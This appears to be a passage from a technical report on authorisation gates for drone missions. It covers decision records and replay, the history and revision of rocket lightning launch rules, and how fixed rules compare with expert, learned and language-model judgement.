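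For each exchange of data, a mission gate's decision record would include the units, the time of observation and the rule for when the data become stale. Without units, a gust stored as "12" could be 12 m/s or 12 knots, which is about 6 m/s. For each human approval, the record would include the person's role, the evidence they viewed and the exact revision of the plan they authorised, so nobody could apply the approval to a later plan.

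Papantoniou and Hilton work through one invented example, finding facilities within 5 km of a flood-warning area. Two datasets use incompatible coordinate systems, so the system rejects the step with the code CRS_MISMATCH. It then adds a conversion step to a new revision of the plan and keeps the old revision unchanged.

ANASSA is a design with no results from real use. Papantoniou and Hilton evaluated it themselves by checking that its parts were complete and consistent, and they leave testing to a future implementation. It is a good source of fields to consider for a decision record, but it provides no evidence that such a record helps investigators reach better conclusions.

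### Replaying a decision

To replay a decision, an engineer runs the recorded inputs through the recorded version of the rules. The result must match the original decision. If it doesn't, something that affected the decision is missing from the record or wrong in it.

There are several common causes:

- **The gate stored only the verdict.** A record with "power: review" but no charge reading leaves nothing to run.
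- **Somebody changed a limit without changing the version number.** A digest of the rule file would reveal this.
- **A rule looked something up while it was running.** The clock or a website may give a different answer today.

Open Policy Agent can store the answers to such lookups for "decision replay". But if an entry is too large to upload, the program drops those answers and keeps the rest. A long restriction list might exceed the limit. A gate that fixes all its inputs before the first check can store them as ordinary input instead.

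If a replay fails, the engineer can change one thing at a time to find the cause. For example, running the old inputs and rules on the old software, and then on the new software, shows whether a software update caused the failure. Vendors sell tools for part of this work. Styra, for instance, documents a replay mode that shows which policies contributed to a logged decision.

Which inputs to keep depends on what the operator may want to test later. The recorded charge of 78% is enough to replay the power check, but testing a new method of estimating charge would require the voltage, current and temperature from which the software calculated that figure.

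Some records may never reach storage. Open Policy Agent has an optional limit on log entries per second and discards any above it. A gate with such a limit would lose most records when a whole fleet requests launch approval at once. Storing each record before issuing the approval is safer, although a full disk would then ground the fleet.

Replay can show that a case would go to a reviewer again, but it cannot reproduce the human decision, because another reviewer, or the same one on another day, might decide differently.

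### Testing a new threshold on old cases

An operator can also run old inputs through new rules to see which results change. Suppose it has records of 10,000 requests under the example's wind rule, which sends a request to review if gusts are between 10 and 12 m/s and blocks it if they are higher. The figures are invented, and every request passed all the other checks.

| Forecast gusts | Requests | Result | Missions flown |
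|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m/s | 8,900 | go | 8,900 |
| Above 10, up to 11 m/s | 500 | human review | 450 |
| Above 11, up to 12 m/s | 300 | human review | 240 |
| Above 12, up to 13 m/s | 200 | blocked | 0 |
| Above 13 m/s | 100 | blocked | 0 |

Lowering the limit to 11 m/s would block 300 more requests, 240 of which led to flights. The operator can check the logs of those flights. If they show that the drone had trouble holding its course on six of them, the stricter limit would have prevented those six but also blocked 234 that seemed fine, although some of those may also have been false gos.

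Raising the limit to 13 m/s, with review up to that point, would add 200 reviews to the existing 800. This estimate is useful for planning staffing, but dispatchers who had stopped requesting flights on windy days might start again, which would make the real increase larger. The replay doesn't show how many of the 200 missions would have been unsafe, because none of them flew.

A real test should run every check, not just the one that changed. Some missions that the wind rule blocked may also have had a closed route or a low battery, and those missions would stay blocked under any wind limit.

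The NTSB (2020) rescored the Survival Flight accident on a fuller worksheet, in effect replaying a single case. The higher score is good evidence that the fuller worksheet would have flagged that flight. Measuring how many safe flights the worksheet would have stopped would require replaying hundreds of ordinary ones.

### Blocked missions have no outcome

A gate that blocks too many missions can look perfect in its own records, because every mission it approved went well and nobody knows how the rest would have gone. Lenders have the same problem with loan applications, since they don't find out whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid.

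Some evidence of whether a block was correct is available without flying the mission. If the gate blocked a mission because of forecast gusts of 14 m/s and weather stations along the route later measured 6 m/s, the forecast was wrong and the block was probably false. Such measurements can't test the wind limit itself, because if the wind did reach 12.5 m/s, they wouldn't show whether the drone could have flown safely.

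Approved flights inside the band are also weak evidence about the flights reviewers refused. Reviewers presumably approve the easier cases, such as a sheltered route, so the 240 flights in the table were probably safer than the other 60 would have been. Test flights over empty ground, with a pilot ready to take over, give better evidence about winds near or above the limit.

Occasionally another operator flies a refused mission, as Survival Flight did after two others had declined. The flight crashed, which supported their decisions but is weak evidence about refusals in general. Investigators don't write a report when a second company safely completes a flight that the first refused, so the known cases are mostly those that ended badly.

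### False inputs and unread evidence

A record can be complete and replay perfectly even if its inputs are false. If the dock's wind sensor jams at 0 m/s, the record contains a wind of 0 m/s with a correct source and time, and every replay passes. The drone's own estimate of the wind in flight might reveal the fault.

The gate can record that it showed the reviewer the mean wind and that the page was open for 40 seconds, but not whether the reviewer read or understood the number. The reviewer's name shows only whose account was used to make the decision. Similarly, a LAANC acknowledgement shows that somebody responded through the operator's account, but that person may not have been the one about to fly.

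The duration of each review is still worth recording. A reviewer who approves twenty missions in four seconds each has almost certainly not looked up the wind. A long review is weaker evidence that the reviewer did check, since they may have been doing something else.

### Tampering and privacy

A database can overwrite a value without leaving a trace, unlike the paper form at Survival Flight, where the crossed-out letter stayed visible after somebody changed an amber rating to green. A gate's records should therefore only allow additions, so that a correction appears as a new entry beside the old one. Each entry can also contain a digest of the previous entry, so that a later change shows up as a mismatch. Someone who controls the whole database could recalculate every digest, so the operator should regularly send the latest one to an outside party.

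LAANC has some protection against altered records because the supplier and the FAA each hold a history of every operation and can query the other's. If one side altered its copy, the two would differ. Small differences can also have other causes, and the FAA attributes some to message delays.

Decision records also contain personal data, such as customers' addresses, operators' telephone numbers and reviewers' names. Open Policy Agent can remove or replace sensitive fields before it uploads a log entry, and it lists the affected fields in the entry. If a rule used one of those fields, the change prevents an exact replay of the decision. An operator that removes the delivery address must still keep enough of the route to repeat the airspace check, and that route may reveal the address.

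LAANC suppliers must let operators request a copy of their data or its deletion. A supplier can delete the data once the operation has reached a final state, which seems to conflict with the 45-day rule if the request comes the day after a flight. Whoever runs a gate can reduce such conflicts by storing names and telephone numbers separately from the technical inputs. They could then delete the personal details on request and still use the wind, battery charge and verdicts to test new rules.

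## How fixed limits are set and revised: lightning rules for rocket launches

Rocket launches have a long public record of how operators chose and changed their limits, which authorisation gates for drones are too new to have. The lightning launch commit criteria are the weather rules that keep US rockets away from lightning in flight, and they date back to 1969. The current version, which NASA (2023) publishes as a technical standard, has 35 numbered requirements, and US Space Force and FAA regulations refer to it. People apply the rules without an automatic gate, but the rules are still hard limits, because an operator may launch only if the weather satisfies all of them.

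Most of the rules concern triggered lightning. According to Roeder and McNamara's *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, a rocket and its long, hot, electrically conductive exhaust plume concentrate the electric field that already exists around some clouds, making it over 100 times stronger near the rocket. If the field then exceeds what air can withstand, lightning strikes the rocket, even where none would have occurred naturally.

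### Apollo 12 and Atlas/Centaur-67

Apollo 12 triggered lightning twice within a minute of lift-off on 14 November 1969. The National Research Council's *Meteorological Support for Space Operations* (1988) reports that the spacecraft lost communication and its orientation reference, three fuel cells disconnected, and nine minor sensors failed permanently. The mission still succeeded. Until then, the only lightning rule had been to avoid flying through thunderstorm clouds, and the first rules about triggered lightning were introduced after the incident.

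Another rocket, Atlas-38, may have triggered lightning in 1976. Its radio data degraded for about 30 seconds, but it completed its mission. Apparently nobody looked very closely into whether it had triggered lightning, and the rules stayed the same.

On 26 March 1987, Atlas/Centaur-67 took off in heavy rain with a military communications satellite on board. About 48 seconds later, the rocket triggered a lightning flash that changed a single word in its guidance computer's memory. The engines swivelled, and the rocket turned sideways and broke apart. The rocket had cost $78 million and the satellite $83 million.

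A field mill, which measures the electric field at the ground, read −7,360 volts per metre near the launch pad at lift-off, according to UPI (1987). A reading of −1,000 would have been enough to delay a space shuttle. But the Los Angeles Times' *Rocket May Have Sustained 9 Lightning Strikes* reported that NASA used this data only for shuttle launches. A NASA spokesman said that the Atlas programme had just one electrical limit, which ruled out a launch if anyone spotted lightning within 5 miles of the pad. Nobody had, so by this account the launch broke no rule.

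A month later, the investigation board concluded instead that the launch had violated existing weather rules, according to Stars and Stripes' *Weather blamed for rocket's loss* (1987). The board's chairman, Jon Busse, said that applying those rules rigorously would have stopped it. Air Force forecasters approved the launch four minutes before ignition although they had the data to refuse, and nobody in the Air Force or NASA argued against launching. The board's finding deserves more weight than the spokesman's account because he spoke before the investigation had finished.

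The accident therefore had two causes. The Atlas rules did not use the field mills, and fixing that required a new rule. Staff had also failed to apply the existing rules, which another rule would not have fixed. The lightning researcher Martin Uman complained at the time that the forecasters got no courses in atmospheric electricity. By the mid-2000s, launch weather officers in Florida needed 21 days of full-time training and had to recertify every year.

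### The rule for attached anvil clouds

An anvil cloud is the flat, spreading top that blows off a thunderstorm or other tall cloud. It can carry electric charge a long way from where the charge formed. One rule covers anvils that are still attached to their parent cloud, if the parent's top is or ever was at a height where the temperature is −10 °C or colder. The rule depends on how close the rocket will come to the anvil, in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km):

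| Closest distance to the anvil | Basic rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Through it, or up to 3 miles | Do not launch | The anvil within 5 miles of the flight path is entirely colder than 0 °C, and radar reflectivity is below 7.5 dBZ at every point within 1 mile of the path |
| Over 3 and up to 5 miles | Wait 3 hours after any lightning in the anvil or its parent | The anvil within 5 miles is entirely colder than 0 °C |
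| Over 5 and up to 10 miles | Wait 30 minutes after any such lightning | The anvil within 10 miles is entirely colder than 0 °C |
| Over 10 miles | No restriction under this rule | |

Radar reflectivity, in dBZ, measures how strongly the ice and water in a cloud reflect a radar beam.

In an invented example, a launch is due at 15:00 and the rocket will pass 4 miles from an anvil cloud. The parent storm is 20 miles away and last produced lightning at 13:10. Under the basic rule, the launch has to wait until 16:10, but the rule allows it at 15:00 if the part of the anvil within 5 miles of the rocket's path is entirely below freezing. If the wind then carries the anvil to within 2 miles of the path, being below freezing is no longer enough, and the team also needs the radar readings. A reading of 9 dBZ close to the path rules out the launch, no matter how long ago the last lightning was.

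The basic rule requires little more than measurements of distance and time, but the exceptions require temperature and radar data, so an operator with better instruments can launch more often. A drone gate could similarly apply a lower wind limit when it has only a forecast, and a higher one, still within the manufacturer's limit, when it also has measurements from the route.

The rule covers only *non-transparent* clouds, meaning those that blur objects seen through them or reflect radar at 0 dBZ or more. It can be unclear which rule applies, because the remains of a thunderstorm may count as a detached anvil or as a "debris cloud". The team must then apply every rule that might fit, and a violation of any one stops the launch.

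### Clear and convincing evidence

Before launching, the operator must have "clear and convincing evidence that none of the criteria is violated". A lack of evidence of danger isn't enough, so the operator can't launch when the evidence is unclear. Roeder and McNamara, who worked for the Air Force squadron that forecasts for Florida launches, describe how the squadron applied this standard in the mid-2000s. A team of up to eight people had to agree unanimously, and if any member had a doubt, the rule counted as violated. Changing a rule's status from violated to satisfied also required the team director's approval.

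The standard forbids operators to turn off an instrument so that they appear to meet a requirement. This addresses the problem of the unplugged wind sensor, where missing data leads to a better result. However, the 2005 rules allowed a countdown to continue after an actual, confirmed failure of one or more field mills.

People may also stop a launch when no rule is broken. If the weather team sees a lightning hazard that the rules don't cover, it "will report the hazardous condition to the final approval authority for launch". That person decides whether the hazard is real and, if it is, must not launch. Earlier versions called this the "Good Sense" rule. According to Local 10's *NASA Artemis II* (2026), the weather team for NASA's Artemis II Moon mission reported to the launch director, who made the decision.

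People can therefore use their judgement as an additional reason to stop a launch, but not to override a rule. An operator who thinks a rule is too strict can propose an alternative, but must show clearly and convincingly that it is at least as safe. The Good Sense rule still depends on somebody speaking up, which nobody did in 1987.

Space Launch Delta 45's *Launch Forecast FAQs* defines the "probability of violation" in its published forecasts as the chance that the weather will break a lightning rule or one of the mission's own limits, such as surface wind, during the launch window, so a figure of 40% does not mean a 40% chance of lightning.

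### The advisory panel and the written rationales

After the 1987 accident, several studies and working groups produced competing recommendations. The Air Force squadron and NASA responded by setting up what is now the Lightning Advisory Panel, a group of scientists who are independent of launch operations. Roeder and McNamara describe the steps for changing a rule:

1. Somebody proposes a change to the panel, or the panel proposes one itself.
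2. The panel discusses it and makes a recommendation.
3. The weather staff at the launch sites decide whether to accept it.
4. Safety offices, launch companies and other organisations give their agreement.
5. The Air Force and NASA give final approval.
6. Weather officers train and take tests on the new rule before it comes into force.

This process is slow, and changing even one word means going back to the panel. But nobody can loosen a limit on launch day to meet a tight schedule.

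The panel also writes down the reasons for every rule and definition. According to *Rationales for the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* (Willett, Merceret and colleagues, 2016), launch operators and safety staff kept asking where the increasingly complex rules had come from. The panel published the first rationales in 2010 and a revision in 2016.

A recorded rationale makes a limit easier to change safely because whoever revises it can see which evidence it depends on. For the example drone's wind limit, one sentence might be enough: "12 m/s comes from the manual, which does not specify whether the limit is for mean wind or gusts, so we compare gusts." If the manufacturer later explains that it meant mean wind, the operator knows what to revise. Without that sentence, a new manager might think the check was a mistake or be afraid to change it.

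Rationales go out of date when the rules change. The 2016 document covers recommendations from August 2014, and NASA warns in the 2023 standard that the 2016 document may not reflect the latest changes. Willett and colleagues tell launch sites that use older rules to keep using the older rationales. An operator could keep limits and rationales matched by storing each rationale in the same file as its limit and giving both one version number.

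### Field measurements and changed limits

The National Research Council's panel worried in 1988 that overcautious rules would leave launch directors no choice but to waive them. On average, they had already issued two waivers for each shuttle launch. The panel wanted NASA to measure how dangerous particular weather conditions were and base the limits on the results. Researchers have since flown aircraft and balloons with field mills through and around clouds, and their data led to several changes:

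| Rule change | Evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–94 | Research flights in 1990–92 | Rockets could fly through taller cumulus clouds, with tops as cold as −5 °C instead of +5 °C |
| 1996 | Balloon flights | Launches could go ahead with ground readings of up to 1,500 volts per metre, instead of 1,000, in a few harmless conditions |
| 2003 | Research flights in 2000–01 | The radar definition of a cloud's edge became stricter, at 0 dBZ instead of 10 |
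| 2005 | The same flights | Rockets could pass closer to anvils, or through them, if the radar readings were low enough |

The 1996 change began with high readings from field mills in Florida, which occurred on some summer mornings just after sunrise with no significant clouds nearby. One such reading nearly caused a shuttle launch to be scrubbed. Balloon measurements showed that the strong field was confined to a shallow layer near the ground and could not trigger lightning. The exemption for these sunrise readings was then extended to shallow fog and smoke, and later to any cause, provided the clouds nearby met certain conditions.

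The 2003 change instead made the rules stricter. The research flights were meant to find safe ways to relax the rules, but they also found dangerous electric fields where the radar reflectivity was close to 5 dBZ, in places the old definition treated as outside the cloud. The weather community tightened the definition at once, two years before it relaxed the anvil rule. An operator that collects data only to justify looser limits should be equally ready to tighten them if it finds a hazard.

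Many of the rules would be unnecessary if launch teams could measure the hazard directly. For years, one rule allowed teams to skip several others if the electric field along the whole flight path was low enough, but the 2009 update removed it because nobody could use it. McNamara, Roeder and Merceret explain in *The 2009 Update To The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* that aircraft measuring the field have to leave the area about 12 minutes before lift-off, and the field can change substantially in that time.

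### The 2009 update and the Atlas launch

The 2009 update, in force from 24 October, changed the anvil rules again, relaxing them in some cases and tightening them in others. If an attached anvil 8 miles from the flight path was entirely below freezing and its parent storm had produced lightning 20 minutes earlier, the rocket had to wait another 10 minutes under the old rule but could launch immediately under the new one. If an anvil 2 miles away had produced no lightning for four hours, the rocket could pass beside it under the old rule, but the new rule also required the anvil to be cold enough and its radar readings low enough.

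On 23 November 2009 an Atlas rocket became the second to launch under the new rules. According to McNamara and colleagues, the old rules would have delayed it by a day, at a cost of $1.4 million. They worked for the organisations responsible for the rules and had reason to present the update as a success, but they would also have known what the old rules required that day. They do not say which cloud or rule was involved.

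The update's radar exception was hard to use because it depended on an average over a large volume of cloud, which weather officers had to estimate by hand. Their method erred on the high side, so it was safe but stopped some launches unnecessarily. The 2023 version instead uses the strongest single reading in a specified volume. A limit that staff can't calculate under time pressure is likely to cause false blocks or mistakes, even if the science behind it is good.

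### The safety record and its cost

According to the 2023 standard, no rocket has intercepted or triggered lightning on launch in the United States since Atlas/Centaur-67 launched and the rules came into rigorous use. NASA still lists that version of the standard as active, but the statement covers launches only up to September 2023, and no published review seems to cover later ones.

Florida had about 30 launches a year in the mid-2000s. At that rate, there would be roughly 1,080 launches in 36 years, and no strikes in that many would give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 360. This record is good evidence that launching under the rules is fairly safe, but weaker evidence that the rules are the reason. Only two launches before the 1988 overhaul had confirmed strikes, which leaves very few events to compare. Training and instruments also improved, and the investigation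 board recommended better lightning protection for future Atlas rockets. A harmless strike might also escape notice.

Roeder and McNamara cite a 1995 study that found the lightning rules delayed 35% of launches from Florida and scrubbed 4.7%. Each scrub cost from $150,000 to over $1 million, depending on the rocket. The scrub rate at Vandenberg in California was slightly higher, at 5.4%, although that coast has very little natural lightning. These figures predate the changes of 1998 and later, so the current rates may be lower.

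Bellue, of the National Weather Service's Spaceflight Meteorology Group, attributes about half of the scrubbed countdowns in Florida over 20 years to weather of all kinds. This includes wind and poor visibility, so the figure does not measure the effect of the lightning rules alone. Weather still causes scrubs. Spaceflight Now reported in November 2025 that clouds had stopped an attempt to launch NASA's ESCAPADE mission.

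### How many of the delays were necessary

The absence of strikes does not show whether the limits are stricter than necessary because, as with blocked drone missions, nobody knows how the stopped launches would have gone. A rule against launching under any cloud would have produced the same record with far more delays.

The Atlas launch of November 2009 is a rare exception because it went ahead in weather that would have delayed it under the old rules. It triggered no lightning, which suggests that a delay would have been unnecessary, but a single launch is weak evidence about later ones.

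Measurements from aircraft are better evidence because they can show whether a blocked cloud was dangerous without risking a rocket. They suggest that one rule was far too cautious. It forbade flight through cloud layers at least 4,500 feet (1.4 km) thick if any part was between 0 and −20 °C. McNamara and colleagues report that the rule blocked flight whenever there was a real threat, but that its false alarm rate was "much higher than 80%". The earlier survey estimated the rate at up to 90%.

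Such a rule can still be worth having. If nine out of ten scrubs are unnecessary and each costs $1.4 million, avoiding one real hazard takes ten scrubs and costs $14 million. The 1987 loss was $161 million. Ignoring inflation, the rule pays for itself if launching into the real hazard would destroy the rocket at least 9% of the time. This calculation leaves out the danger to people on the ground, one of the main reasons for the rules. Lightning can disable the system that destroys a rocket when it goes off course.

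The research flights of 2000–01 were meant to improve this rule too, but a drought left the aircraft with no thick clouds to measure. The 2009 update therefore kept the strict limit, with an exception only for certain high, icy clouds. The 2023 version adds two more exceptions, both for cloud layers with weak radar reflections near the flight path.

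## Fixed rules compared with expert, learned and language-model judgement

The rule about thick cloud layers stops so many safe launches partly because it treats most clouds of a given depth and temperature alike. An experienced forecaster, or a program trained on measurements of thousands of clouds, might recognise the harmless ones. Both would be using adaptive judgement, which means weighing each case on its facts instead of applying a rule written beforehand.

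A mission gate could use such judgement in several ways. Freezing drizzle passes separate checks on temperature and rain, but a pilot who knows about icing would worry about the combination. A dispatcher may know how badly a clinic needs a parcel. Someone who sees a new crane beside the landing pad can respond to it even though no designer foresaw it.

Fixed rules are easier to predict and test. They give the same answer however busy the day is, and an engineer can check that answer before any drone flies. They are also harder to override under pressure. Managers at Survival Flight could challenge a pilot who turned a flight down, but objecting to a 12 m/s wind limit has no effect unless somebody has the authority to change it.

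The choice between a rule and an adaptive judge matters only in cases where they disagree. It depends on how often each is right in those cases and how serious its mistakes are.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have studied this question since the 1920s. They distinguish *clinical prediction*, in which an expert thinks the facts over, from *mechanical prediction*, in which a formula, table or program combines them. The best-known review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), is a meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate. It was substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

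Grove and Meehl (1996) gave an earlier account of the same meta-analysis in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The meta-analysis covered 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcy. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Of the studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 showed about equal accuracy and 8 favoured the experts.

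In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. Their experience and training made little difference. The formulas probably did better partly because people weigh the same fact differently from one case to the next.

In an early comparison involving 3,000 prisoners in Illinois, a sociologist counted how many of 21 factors were in each prisoner's favour, and three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, whereas the count produced a prediction for every prisoner. A gate that made the psychiatrists' kinds of errors would be good at recognising safe missions but poor at catching unsafe ones.

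Medical studies since then have been less favourable to formulas. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, separately counted missed diagnoses, which resemble false go decisions. In 36 of 46 comparisons, rules and doctors missed similar proportions of diagnoses. In two, the rules missed fewer but wrongly classified more people as ill.

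A 2024 paper on treatment for self-injury, *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, found no significant difference between the accuracy of a learned model (67%) and that of the clinicians (63%). Adding the clinicians' predictions to the model did not improve it, and the clinicians' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Formulas usually match experts and often beat them, but the size of the advantage depends on the task.

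### The broken leg

The best-known objection is that an expert may know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. If the researcher then learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast, anyone would abandon that estimate.

Grove and Meehl accept the example but doubt that experts' overrides are usually like it. Suppose an expert and a formula make yes-or-no predictions in 100 cases and disagree in 20. If the expert is right in 12 of those, the formula is right in the other 8, so the expert gets four more cases right overall. The studies hardly ever found the experts more accurate, so on average their overrides cannot have been right more often than wrong.

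Some kinds of override may still be justified. Experts often disagree with a formula because they weigh ordinary facts inconsistently, not because they know a special fact. Overrides based on a real special fact, such as a broken leg, could be right most of the time, but results that combine both kinds could hide this. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two. They advised experts to override a formula only in very clear-cut cases.

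### How far the findings transfer to missions

None of this evidence comes from drone launches, and it may not apply to them. The most accurate formulas in the meta-analysis used data from past cases to weight each factor, as regression does. A wind limit copied from a manual has not been fitted to any data. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure for a gate, because it counts a false go and a false block equally.

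The meta-analysis also left out some comparisons in which the experts could decline to predict difficult cases but the formula had to predict them all. A gate with human review reverses this arrangement, since its rules refer doubtful cases to a person. The 136 studies do not directly test that approach.

The finding about combining facts probably applies to mission authorisation. If the gate already has the battery charge, wind and distance, a reviewer is unlikely to improve on a sound energy calculation by weighing the same three numbers intuitively. The reviewer is more useful for finding facts the calculation leaves out.

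The crane is a broken leg in the strict sense because anyone can verify that it is there and it plainly obstructs the landing pad. A feeling that the wind is manageable today can't be verified in the same way, and it doesn't clearly settle whether a launch is safe. Most of the decisive facts missing from a gate's inputs are probably reasons to stay on the ground, such as a crane, smoke or children near the pad. It is harder to think of a missing fact that would make a launch safe in gusts above the manufacturer's limit.

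### Learned choices during a mission

A learned model derives its rule from past cases. Polychronis, Pournaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Take Stay-or-Go Decisions in Data-driven Drone Missions*, tested several such models on a narrow problem. A drone visits a series of points, for instance to look for pests in a field, and its computer needs 10 seconds to process the data from each. The drone can stay until the result is ready or go on to the next point. It wastes the 10 seconds if it stays and there is nothing to do, but has to fly back if it leaves and there are pests to spray.

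The most consistent method was a perceptron, a very simple neural network. For each point, it adds up recent results from that point and others within 150 m:

total = small starting value + sum of (result × time at stake × weight)

The method uses results from only the last two missions. Each result is +1 if the drone had to act and −1 if it did not. The time at stake is the time a wrong choice would have wasted. Each weight starts at 1 and moves up or down by 0.1, depending on whether its result matched the latest result at the point in question. If the total is above zero, the drone stays.

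Polychronis and colleagues simulated repeated flights over 81 points, using flight times from a real drone. The chance that a point needed action rose from 20% to 80% and fell again over a series of missions. They compared the perceptron with an older regression method, with a simple counter for each point, and with an ideal method that knew the true probabilities. The table gives the extra mission time compared with the ideal method, first for the worst mission and then for the median one:

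| How the probabilities changed | Regression | Counter | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise, large steps | 19.6% / 9.1% | 12.3% / 4.4% | 5.1% / 0.3% |
| Gradual rise, small steps | 13.5% / 3.8% | 8.4% / 2.6% | 3.3% / 0.1% |
| Abrupt rise, large steps | 18.1% / 9.2% | 17.3% / 5.7% | 13.3% / 2.1% |
| Abrupt rise, small steps | 17.5% / 9.2% | 12.4% / 3.9% | 7.6% / 1.1% |

The paper's main result is an improvement in worst-case mission time of "up to 4.1x". This figure is the ratio of extra time, 13.5% to 3.3%, and the whole mission became about 9% shorter. Two methods based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, had medians similar to the perceptron's but did worse in their worst missions.

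These results are good for saving time, but the drone is already in the air with permission to fly. The models optimise only mission time, and a wrong choice wastes seconds. Learning when to permit a launch is much harder, for two reasons.

First, the drone in the simulation gets feedback after every visit on whether the point needed action, whichever choice it made, but a gate gets no feedback on how a blocked mission would have gone. Second, unsafe missions are rare. If one request in several thousand is unsafe despite passing every check, a method that uses only two earlier missions will nearly always have data from two safe ones and will approve the third. Even with frequent events, the perceptron did worst after abrupt changes. For a gate, an abrupt change might be the arrival of a storm.

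A learned model is better suited to estimating quantities the drone measures on every flight, such as battery consumption in a given wind. The operator can compare each estimate with the actual figure, and a fixed check can compare the estimate with the available charge.

### A language model that reads the regulations

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can process free text that a numerical rule cannot, such as an official notice. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026) describe an assistant they built for people who prepare or review drone safety assessments under European rules. It first searches the official text for relevant passages. A language model then writes an answer using only those passages and cites them. If the passages are insufficient, the model is instructed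 to say so instead of guessing.

In several small tests, the researchers found that the search always ranked the right passage first when a question used the regulation's own wording. When they reworded the question more thoroughly, the right passage was missing from the top ten a quarter of the time. Finding the right passage did not guarantee a good answer, since only half of the answers to questions in the regulation's wording were fully supported by the passages and citations.

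In another test, the assistant classified five drone operations in four ways. It did so ten times for each, and the researchers took the majority answer:

| Classification | Same category on repeated runs | Majority answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Likely regulatory pathway | 83.3% | 66.6% |
| Initial ground risk | 86.7% | 80.3% |
| Initial air risk | 96.7% | 80.3% |
| Expected depth of assessment | 100% | 100% |
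| Overall | 91.7% | 81.8% |

These percentages are rough at best. With five operations, the share of correct majority answers should be a multiple of 20%, but 66.6% and 80.3% are not. The search results also fit 12 questions better than the 15 the paper describes.

The repeated runs still show a problem with using a model as a gate. The same operation did not always get the same category, so a mission could pass on one attempt and fail on the next. A majority vote makes the answer steadier, but if the model is consistently wrong about the regulatory pathway, the majority answer will be wrong too.

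Immordino and colleagues limit the assistant to decision support and leave every conclusion to a qualified person. A reviewer at a gate could similarly use it to find the relevant paragraph of a long notice, and then read the paragraph. The danger is that an answer can leave out an exception and still look complete.

### AeroEval and AI-written missions

Language models can also write the mission itself, as a program that flies the drone. Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, describe software that checks such programs before a real flight. The checks run in stages:

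1. Ordinary code checks whether the program is valid and uses commands that exist on the drone. A language model helps to check the order of the commands.
2. A language model checks whether the program does what the user asked, for example whether a delivery mission returns to its base.
3. The program flies a simulated drone.
4. A final check examines the simulated flight. If there is a reference path, ordinary code compares the two. Otherwise a language model looks for collisions, wrong altitudes and areas that the drone missed.

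If a stage fails, the software sends the reason to the model that wrote the program, and the model tries again. After 15 failed attempts, including the first, the software stops and refers the mission to a person.

The program checks and the flight check caught different mistakes. When Astu and colleagues used only the program checks, delivery drones flew into a building in 8 of 10 simulated runs, because nothing in the code looked wrong. With up to three rewrites allowed, 44% of runs ended in an accepted mission with the program checks alone, 56% with the flight check alone, and 88% with both.

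With the full 15 attempts, 44 of 50 runs of the more complex missions ended in an accepted program, and the other six went to a person. With one attempt and no feedback, 17 of 50 runs ended in an accepted program. AeroEval's own checks determined which runs counted as successes, so the 44 may include faulty missions. On 20 simpler navigation tasks, successes rose from 11 to 19. This result is more reliable because ordinary code compared the paths.

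Experts also labelled 15 simulated flights. The language-model check accepted 3 of the 12 that the experts had rejected, a false-go rate of 25%, and accepted all three good ones. With so few flights, the true rate could be far from 25%. In the radio-tower missions, only six of the 70 programs that reached the flight check passed, so it must have let through less than a quarter of the faulty ones there. Astu and colleagues conclude that the check is not sufficient on its own.

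Repeated attempts make a weak check more dangerous. If the check wrongly accepts 5% of faulty programs and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 faulty programs gets through is 54%. Retrying a wind check until a gust reading happens to fall below the limit creates the same problem. Capping attempts therefore improves safety as well as saving money, and a cap of 15 may be too high.

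The language model judges whether the drone hit a building by reading a written description of the building and a list of the drone's positions. This weakness seems easy to fix, because a geometric calculation would give an exact answer. A gate should calculate every condition it can and use the language model only for questions such as whether the program does what the user meant.

AeroEval also takes too long to run while a drone waits for take-off. A successful run took between about two minutes and 2.4 hours, including the simulation. It belongs in mission planning, before the gate checks wind, battery and airspace. After an expert had reviewed the programs for three accepted missions, the researchers flew each mission once with a small real drone, and all three succeeded.

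Both this study and the regulatory assistant mainly used models that were well behind the best ones by December 2026. Newer models would probably make fewer errors, but an operator would still have to measure a new model's false-go rate on enough dangerous cases before relying on it.

### Cognitive guardrails for drone swarms

Some designs place fixed limits on adaptive judgement. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for drones that search for missing people. A language model interprets clues, such as a hat in a lake, and suggests where to search next. The model can be inconsistent. When the researchers asked it twice whether a damaged blue bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist on a red one, it gave opposite answers.

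The system keeps a probability for each of five search strategies, such as following trails or searching the shoreline. The first guardrail uses *belief entropy*, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. The standard formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each strategy. H is 0 if one strategy is certain and 2.32 if all five are equally likely. The paper gives two examples:

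| Strategy | Low entropy (H = 1.61) | High entropy (H = 2.29) |
|---|---|---|
| Area around the last known position | 65% | 23% |
| Waterways | 12% | 22% |
| Trails | 10% | 22% |
| Shelters | 8% | 21% |
| Contours of the terrain | 5% | 12% |

With low entropy, a drone may act alone within the leading strategy or switch to it, but needs a person's approval to switch to another. With high entropy, it may move between strategies close to the leading one if it informs the operator. In the right-hand column, it would need permission only for the contour search.

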